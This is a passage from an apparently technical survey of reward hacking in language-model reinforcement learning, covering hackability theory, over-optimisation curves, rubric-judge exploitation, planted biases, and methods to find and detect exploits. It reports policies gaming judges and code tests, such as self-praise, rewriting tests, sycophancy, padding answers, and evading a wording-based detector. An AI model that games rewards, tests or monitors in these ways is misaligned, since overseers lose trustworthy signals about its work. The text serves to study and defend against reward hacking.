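When the variance is 900 times smaller, this minimum time is almost ten times longer. The theorem covers basic policy-gradient training. GRPO's rescaling should undo a uniform compression of the rewards like this one, but it also magnifies random errors.

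In an experiment, the team treated one strong reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six other reward models. One of the six ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were compressed into a narrow range, and the policy learned much more slowly from it than from less accurate rewards. The table gives correlations with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data.

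| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be both accurate and slow, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, when the true reward can stall or fall under a less accurate reward.

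Shang and colleagues prove that some reward errors speed up learning. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre answer and −1 for all others, and the policy produces the mediocre answer much more often than the best one. With these rewards, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can keep producing it for a very long time. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. They therefore propose an accuracy measure that ignores an error when the overrated answer still scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, though the correlations stayed below 0.4.

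Their result also shows a limit of EPIC and STARC. Two rewards at distance zero have the same best policy, but an agent may learn it much faster from one than from the other. Shaping works because of this difference in learning speed, which these distances don't measure.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. Malik and colleagues found in 17 training experiments that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave about equally good policies. But results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different base models, even for reward models with top scores. They recommend using the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

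## What makes a generated reward exploitable

A reward can pass the tests in the previous section and still fail in training, because those tests mostly use existing outputs. A reward is *exploitable* if a learner can increase it through behaviour that serves the intended objective worse, including behaviour that nobody saw during testing. This is different from an unreliable reward, which misranks ordinary behaviour.

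*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The self-driving cars' reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The real aim is shorter journeys, which go with a higher average speed when everyone drives normally. After training on this reward, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps of a motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up and raised the average, while the cars queued on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, which penalises commuting time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

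A test on recorded human driving would not have revealed this, because people rarely stop permanently on an on-ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five environments they tested, including insulin dosing and a chat model. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward on ordinary behaviour, but unrestricted training on the proxy produced a worse policy than the ordinary one.

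### The definition of a hackable pair

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define exploitability through the order in which rewards put policies. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward of policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

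J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ raises one reward and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. The table compares this true reward with two proxies that leave rooms out.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy that counts the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
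|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic proxy scores the first policy above the second, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. This makes the proxy hackable, even though cleaning every room gets the top score under both rewards. The other proxy gives the first two policies the same score, but it is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's order among the eight combinations of rooms.

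This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room with some probability, and training makes it clean the bedroom 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom rises by 0.1 on average, and the true reward falls by 0.1.

A short argument shows that this happens to almost every proxy once an agent may choose at random between whole policies:

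1. Suppose two policies tie under the proxy, but π′ has a higher true reward than π.
2. Let the agent follow π′ most of the time and occasionally follow some policy with a lower proxy reward.
3. If it does this rarely enough, its proxy reward is slightly below that of π, while its true reward is still above that of π. That is a reversal.
4. If no policy has a lower proxy reward, mix π with a policy that has a higher one, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

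The argument also works with the two rewards swapped. An unhackable proxy must therefore have ties between the same policies as the true reward, so it must rank all policies in the same order. The only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same value, which is useless for training. A language model can in principle produce any such mixture of responses, because each token's probability can depend on all the tokens before it.

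Many reinforcement learning agents can't mix policies this way because they choose each action from the current state alone, but Skalse and colleagues prove the result for them too. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a direction in which behaviour improves. If two reward functions define different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the average reward under one function and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't prevent this, because such sets still contain every small variation around some policy.

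If only finitely many policies are possible, a useful unhackable proxy almost always exists, as in the cleaning example without randomness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in this theorem, which fails when the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one line.

### Policies that training can reach

One objection is that real learners never try most of these policies, and Skalse and colleagues largely accept it. Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, such as that of a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, even though no one expects training to find such policies. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

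Experiments support the objection. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated small environments with random true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them, then optimised the proxies with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Most of the pairs of true and proxy rewards must have been hackable by the formal definition, yet most experiments didn't show this pattern. But rewards drawn at random may not resemble those that a language model writes.

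Scoring more candidates doesn't always cause hacking either. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a system that picks the highest-scoring of N outputs, some of them unsafe. As N grows, it picks unsafe outputs more often if the reward's errors include more extreme overestimates for them than for safe ones. When the errors for both kinds had equally heavy tails, the share of unsafe picks fell to zero by N = 32.

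Laidlaw and colleagues make the objection precise by comparing each policy with a *base policy*, the ordinary behaviour for which the designer chose the proxy. They count a result as hacking only if the true reward falls below that of the base policy. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy has moved towards behaviour that was rare under the base policy. If the new policy always does something that the base policy did a fraction q of the time, χ² = 1/q − 1.

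Suppose the correlation r is 0.8. If the new policy concentrates on behaviour that made up half of the old behaviour, χ² = 1, and any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. If that behaviour made up only a thousandth of the old behaviour, χ² = 999, and the guarantee requires a proxy gain above 19 standard deviations. A good correlation on ordinary behaviour is therefore almost no evidence that the proxy is accurate on rare behaviour.

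The bound also shows a weakness of relying on reachability, because closeness to the base policy has to be measured by outcomes. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had almost the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that a small change can be enough to reach an exploit near the starting behaviour, while a large change may lead to behaviour that the reward scores accurately. In one production system, an edited prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The model's weights and the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

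So the objection is right that a hackable reward can be safe to use for some amount of training. But nearly all rewards are hackable, so it helps little to know that a particular one is. Developers have to measure how much optimisation is safe for a given reward, because no one can list in advance the policies that a particular training run will reach.

### Over-optimisation curves

Later work builds on the measurements that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or *gold*, reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold reward.

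Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R_bon = d(α − βd)

R_RL = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 16 answers gives a gold reward of 0.99, the best of about 1,400 gives the maximum of 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gives 1.16. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

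Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak gold reward at nearly the same distance from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so the safe distance differs between the two methods.

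The same kind of curve appears even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference data and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one:

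attainable gain ∝ √(min(log M, K))

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by 41%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the starting policy can't increase the attainable gain, but it can still lead to over-optimisation. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

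In most of these studies, the gold reward is itself a model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train their chat policy on the gold model for comparison, because they found that with enough optimisation a policy could hack that model too.

### Rubric rewards against a reference panel

Rubrics show a similar divergence. In the creative-writing experiment by Motwani and colleagues, the fixed rubric's reward rose almost to its maximum even though the policy had stopped improving. This result alone isn't enough to tell whether the judge misapplied the rubric or the rubric measured the wrong things.

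Scale AI designed the study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to separate these explanations. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, in separate runs, on science questions, each with its own rubric. A single judge provided the training reward. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a *reference panel* that graded responses with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

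The team ran each subject with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both.

Every 25 training steps, the team checked which criteria the policy had just started to satisfy according to the training judge. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

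exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Each criterion has a weight, w. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If a response gains credit for three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the first, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
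|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that no panel member thought the response met. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

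The rate needs careful interpretation because it measures only changes. A judge that makes random mistakes will sometimes credit a criterion it rejected 25 steps earlier, even if the response is no better. As real progress slows, these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit. Part of the rise could therefore occur even if the policy learns no new exploits.

Other measurements show that the weak judge harmed training. In its medical run, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.6% by step 450. The panel was a reasonable standard, since its unanimous rejections agreed with the verdicts of medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

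### Three kinds of judging error

The team collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel had rejected, then used GPT-5.4 to describe why each one was wrong. Nearly all fell into three types of similar size. Suppose a criterion requires the response to warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and to recommend asking a pharmacist.

- *Partial satisfaction* (36.0%): the response gives the warning but doesn't mention a pharmacist, and the judge still gives full credit.
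- *Implicit content treated as explicit* (34.6%): the response says only that some painkillers may be unsuitable, and the judge infers the rest.
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%): the response discusses ibuprofen's effect on the stomach, and the judge accepts it because the topic is close enough.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. Better judges therefore seem to make the same kinds of errors less often. These errors are subtler than the appended problems that fooled a generative reward model.

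### The self-internalization gap

Consulting three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. The team also found a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each question. The same policy then computes how probable each response is with the rubric and without it:

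Δ = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If the responses average −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy answers much as it would if it could see the rubric.

The gap is informative because the untrained model could already follow a rubric when given one. In medicine, the panel gave it a reward of 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without. Training with the weak judge never raised the reward without the rubric above 0.38. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge it did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

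But the gap measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric. It can't reveal that following the rubric makes answers worse.

### Judging errors and omissions from the rubric

The team also had the same three panel models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. The graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

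Without the rubric, the graders also rated five specific qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Responses nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. Criteria that reward a response for containing something dominate these rubrics, and the policy's success on them rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Its success on criteria about avoiding errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

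Two different faults can look like reward hacking. An *error in applying the reward* occurs when a judge gives the wrong verdict on a criterion. In the sodium bicarbonate example, the judge would make this error if it accepted an answer recommending 400 mEq as recommending about 150 mEq. An *omission from the reward* occurs when the rubric leaves out something that matters. For example, an answer that met every criterion but also invented a dangerous drug interaction would get full marks even from a perfect judge.

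Comparing two judges that use the same rubric reveals judging errors, and comparing the same judges with and without the rubric reveals what the rubric omits. Replacing the weak training judge with the strong one cut the loss in overall quality from about 2.3 points to 1 in medicine, and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science. Much of the loss therefore came from judging errors. The strong judge still made some errors, but these can't explain all of the remaining loss, because the graders preferred the trained model when they used the rubric.

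The size of the omission effect is less certain. When grading without a rubric, the models had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a long one with several mistakes. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it disadvantages a policy that has learned to write long answers. No human graders repeated the comparison, and the team trained only one policy in each setting.

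The effect was also smaller on HealthBench, where the physicians' rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults. The overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41 there. This is consistent with the missing criteria causing the loss, although a direct test would have to train policies on both versions of the same rubric.

### CHERRL's planted biases

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to know which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score as a sum:

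score = true reward + bias + random noise

Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a known bias to an ordinary judge. The ordinary judge gives a clean score, and a second judge checks for one irrelevant feature, such as praise of the response within the response itself. The training reward is

biased score = clean score + α·b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. If one response has a clean score of 0.9 and another has 0.6 but praises itself, the second wins by 1.1 to 0.9.

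Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health tasks, testing a bonus for each of four features per task. In six of the eight settings, the policy exploited the bonus, so the biased score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The policy never discovered the bonus in the other two, which rewarded blessing phrases in instruction following and a special format in health answers, possibly because such features are rare in those tasks.

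For the other six, the table gives the step at which exploitation became visible and the policy's final score on a benchmark for the task. The *odds ratio* covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value of 0.5 means the odds that a successful response had the feature were half those for an unsuccessful one.

| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Final benchmark score |
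|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| | Special format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each task, exploitation began earlier when the feature was more common in good responses, plausibly because training on the clean part of the score already makes such a feature more frequent, so the policy soon encounters the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, which delayed its discovery but didn't prevent it. A run that shows no exploitation after 400 steps may therefore still develop it by step 500.

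How fast exploitation spread after that depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the special format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. The format spread most slowly, and changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 barely changed how fast it spread. A stronger model might produce the format more easily and exploit it faster.

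Without a planted bias, training raised the benchmark scores from 31.7 to 33.3 for instruction following and from 42.8 to 47.4 for health. All six exploited runs ended below these trained scores. But two of the health policies finished above the starting model, so they wouldn't count as hacked under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the benchmark stood for the true reward. In such cases, exploitation reduces the improvement from training, and comparing the policy only with the starting model wouldn't reveal the loss.

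CHERRL's clean score still comes from a language model applying a rubric. The environment can show when a policy exploits a planted judging error, but if a response gets worse in a way the rubric doesn't cover, neither the clean score nor the score with the planted error falls.

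## Searching for exploits before and during training

CHERRL planted a known bias, but nobody knows the flaws in a real reward in advance. Developers search for them with an attacker, usually a language model, that tries to get a high score for bad work. Each success reveals a flaw to repair. The search can start before training and continue during it.

### Attacking a rubric before training

RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Rubric Armor*, starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the question alone. Every criterion counts equally. The system then repeats five steps:

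1. An *attacker* writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault in it.
2. A *verifier* grades the answer against the rubric. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A *quality judge* reads the question, the answer and the described fault, but not the rubric or the grades. It decides whether the fault is really there and does substantial harm.
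4. If the judge confirms the fault, a *repair agent* revises the rubric to catch it.
5. The verifier grades the same answer again. The system keeps the revision only if the answer now fails a criterion and a *review agent* finds the other valid criteria intact.

For example, one answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital, so the answer got full marks until the repair added a check of the continent. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

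Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better response the higher reward in 77.09% of cases, counting ties as half. The best competing method reached 73.97%, and the directly written rubrics reached 70.11%. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain didn't come from adding criteria.

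Two reduced versions show which parts of the attack matter:

| Version | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly written rubric, no attack | 70.11% |
| Attacker describes possible faults but writes no answer | 71.69% |
| Attacker writes an answer that meets the rubric, without a deliberate fault or a quality check | 72.80% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

On one set of difficult chat questions, rubrics revised by describing their faults without writing an answer scored 69.08%, compared with 74.67% for unrevised rubrics. Changing a rubric to fix an imagined fault can penalise good answers.

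The team then trained three policies on 2,000 real user questions. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, often by a small margin. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares responses with those of a reference model, the length-corrected win rate of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with RubricArmor, compared with 22.8% with the best competing rubrics. For Qwen3-4B the two methods were almost level, at 42.4% and 42.2%. GPT-4.1-mini gave the training rewards and GPT-4.1 graded the results, so the two may share some preferences. The tests also measure answer quality, not how often the trained policies exploited the rubrics, so they are only indirect evidence of reduced hacking.

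Each round takes several model calls per question, but developers run the searches only once, before training. More than half of the searches stopped early.

### Turning each exploit into a permanent test

A repaired exploit can return when someone changes the code. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, guard against this in a simulated online clothing shop, which an agent runs for 30 days or more. The agent's score combines profit (70%), reliable service (20%) and attendance (10%). The team looked for exploits in 756 recorded attempts and in the simulator's code. It closed each one and wrote a test that fails if the exploit comes back. Three examples:

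| Exploit | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Quit after 5 of 60 half-day periods | Full marks for attendance, because only the periods played counted | 5/60, or 0.08 |
| Leave orders open until the end | The simulator cancelled them without a fine | Every order that has come due counts |
| Refund 80% of the price | Full credit for handling the return | Credit in proportion to the refund |

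A scripted *exploiter* policy also replays every exploit in the catalogue whenever the team recalibrates the scores. It now scores 0.04 on average, while honest policies that trade average between 0.46 and 0.76. Raghuvanshi and colleagues report the earlier payoffs only for individual exploits, so the overall drop is unknown.

The exploiter's low score shows that the known exploits are still closed. To look for others, the team ran 300 episodes of random search and 300 of hill climbing, which keeps changes that raise the score. Random search reached 0.21 and hill climbing reached 0.40 on a task with a pass mark of 0.72. Both methods are weak attackers compared with a language model, but they and the scripted replays are cheap, while one attempt by a language model at the shorter tasks costs between about $1 and $31.

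Language models can write regression tests to block faulty patches, but they often get them wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), 61.9% of the tests a model wrote for this purpose also rejected the developer's correct patch. A language-model judge marked seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. The repair loop cost $3.60 with a filter that discards tests the correct patch fails, and $5.57 without it.

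### Why the score alone cannot expose an exploit

During training, the highest-scoring answers can include both exploits and good answers. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with a reward above 0.85, and found average rewards of 0.91 and 0.89 respectively. The averages are close partly because the team selected both groups for high scores. But training pushes a policy towards this same range, and a cap on the score would penalise both groups alike.

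Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, uses more information than the score. A reward model computes a long list of numbers for each answer, then condenses the list into a single score. Two answers can get the same score from very different lists. The *Auditor*, a small neural network, uses this list to estimate the probability A that the answer is genuine. On the same 1,000 answers, its average estimate was 0.89 for the genuine ones and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

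The Auditor needs exploits to learn from, so a second language model, the *Hacker*, trains against the reward model to produce them. Its reward is

R + λ log A

where R is the reward model's score and λ sets how much detection costs, and a KL penalty keeps its text plausible. At A = 0.9 the Hacker loses 0.11λ, and at A = 0.1 it loses 2.3λ, so it learns to score highly without looking suspicious.

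Some of the Hacker's answers are simply good. To choose training examples for the Auditor, the method compares each answer with a preferred and a rejected human-ranked answer to the same prompt:

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the reward for the Hacker's answer exceeds the reward for the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers. C is high if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. Suppose the rewards are 0.2 for the rejected answer, 0.6 for the preferred one and 0.9 for the Hacker's, so G = 0.75. If C = 0.9, then S is 0.075, and the Hacker's answer is probably better than the preferred one. If C = 0.2, then S is 0.6, which suggests an exploit.

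After this contest, a new policy trains on the reward R · A^γ, with the Auditor fixed. With γ = 2 and the averages above, a genuine answer keeps a reward of 0.72, while an exploit keeps only 0.04. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Behaviour | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Reward adjusted by the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
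| Giving in to a user's wrong objection | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Gaming visible code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Average length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |

The Auditor greatly reduced all three exploits, and the share of programs that passed held-out tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. But the policy still gamed the code tests almost five times as often as before training.

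An Auditor works best on the kind of exploit its Hacker found. Auditors trained on flattery or on length detected the other kind of exploit fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test domain was code, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The method requires training an extra policy and a classifier. It also needs access to the reward model's internal numbers, so it can't be used with a judge that returns only text. Beigi and colleagues add that it may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data.

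### Rubric Dropout and knowing when to stop

A rubric has no Auditor, but varying it during training can make it a less predictable target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at every step. All answers to the same prompt lose the same criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores from different rubrics.

Suppose answer A beats its group by four points on a single criterion, while answer B beats it by one point on each of four. If half of the criteria are removed at random, both still lead by two points on average. But A's lead disappears half the time and B's only once in 16, so training reinforces broad improvements more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. The team offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

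GPT-4o-mini gave the training rewards. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also graded answers to separate benchmark questions. In medicine without dropout, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table gives Sonnet's scores for Qwen3-8B, where "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

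| Criteria removed | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Yang and colleagues recommend removing 30–50% of the rubric. At 60%, the medical score late in training was half a point lower than without dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. The medical evidence is thin because nearly every setting was run only once. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model trained twice with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because they appeared at all three model sizes and reached seven points.

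Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If two criteria duplicate each other, removing half of the criteria at random drops both only about a quarter of the time. *Block Dropout* groups similar criteria and removes them together, which raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Stopping training on time would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the best checkpoints scored 31.2% and 67.5%, above the late scores of every dropout run. A held-out judge can therefore grade the same separate questions at regular intervals, with training ending once the scores it gives have fallen over several checks. Individual scores are noisy, so the highest of 30 is probably slightly too high, and a different judge should grade the chosen checkpoint.

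Dropout needs no extra judge calls. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge for the same text, and in medicine it graded 1,000 answers at every check. As a warning sign, the self-internalization gap described earlier is cheaper than the exploitation rate.

### How well models recognise reward hacking

When a held-out score falls, someone has to read the policy's attempts to find out what it is doing wrong, and there are usually too many for people to read. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 programming conversations, 249 of them free of hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 generated all the conversations, and software engineers checked them. The hacks cover 54 types, such as rewriting a test or raising a time limit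 instead of speeding up the code.

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each conversation alone and 63% when it compared several at once. These are F1 scores, averaged over hacked and clean conversations. Comparison helped most when most of the conversations in the group were clean. Models were much better at naming mechanical hacks, such as changed tests, than hacks that depend on the purpose of the work. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the conversation had accepted the result.

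Newer results are better on average. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined data from several sources and found a best AUC of 0.962. But the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and another set of long, tool-using attempts than on the other sources. The best detector raised false alarms on 3.5% of clean attempts. If 10 of 1,000 attempts are hacks, a detector with that rate would flag about 35 clean attempts and at most 10 hacks.

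False alarms are a problem when a detector also controls the reward, because they discourage honest work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that gave zero reward to code that passed the tests if an additional judge flagged it as a hack. The policy can also learn to avoid detection. In *HackTrace* (2026), a policy evaded a penalty based on the wording of its code, but a detector that read the policy's internal activations kept working. Running that detector takes only about as much compute as generating one more token.

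Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, search for exploits with an agent that sees only the rubrics, answers and visible scores. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs and narrows down the step at which it began.

### From failed attacks to safety

After all this searching, a developer may find no more exploits and conclude that the reward is safe. That conclusion needs three assumptions:

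1. The attacker would have found any exploit that training can reach.
2. The judge would have recognised it as an exploit.
3. Neither the reward nor the learner's abilities change afterwards in a way that opens a new one.

In Rajan's experiments, a stronger attacker found exploits in many more tasks. On 49 bug-fixing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11, meaning patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the developer's patch. With the same prompt, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs (57.8% on average), and in 35 tasks altogether. At least 24 of the 38 tasks in which Sonnet 4 found no exploit were therefore exploitable. Later runs of Sonnet 5.5 also found exploits in a third of the 21 tasks where its first run had found none. Not every difference in behaviour is a mistake, but Sonnet 5.5 still found more exploits when only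 inputs described in the bug report were counted (21.8% of tasks, compared with 8.2% for Sonnet 4). The attacks and the checks of the patches cost $14.36 in model calls, so repeating a search with a stronger model is often affordable.

The learner also gets more attempts than most attackers. An exploit that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would escape 300 random attempts 97% of the time. A training run that samples 100,000 answers would produce it about ten times, and each reward would make it more common. A deliberate attacker can partly compensate for having fewer attempts by searching specifically for exploits. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a "hack agent" found many exploits that had not appeared in training. The developers repaired the environments and repeated the attack until the agent found nothing more.

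One way to measure an attacker's strength is to plant known exploits in tasks and count how many it finds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants exploits whose use a program can detect with certainty, though it does so to measure how often models cheat. An attacker that misses half of the planted exploits has probably missed unplanted ones too, but the planted ones may be easier to find than those nobody has thought of.

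Even a strong attacker tests only the exploits it comes up with. Rajan's agents failed to cheat on any of 61 science tasks, but resubmitting altered versions of the correct outputs revealed loose grading that the attacks had missed. RubricArmor counts an attack as successful only if the answer gets full marks, so it can miss a trick that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.6, even though GRPO would still reinforce that trick.

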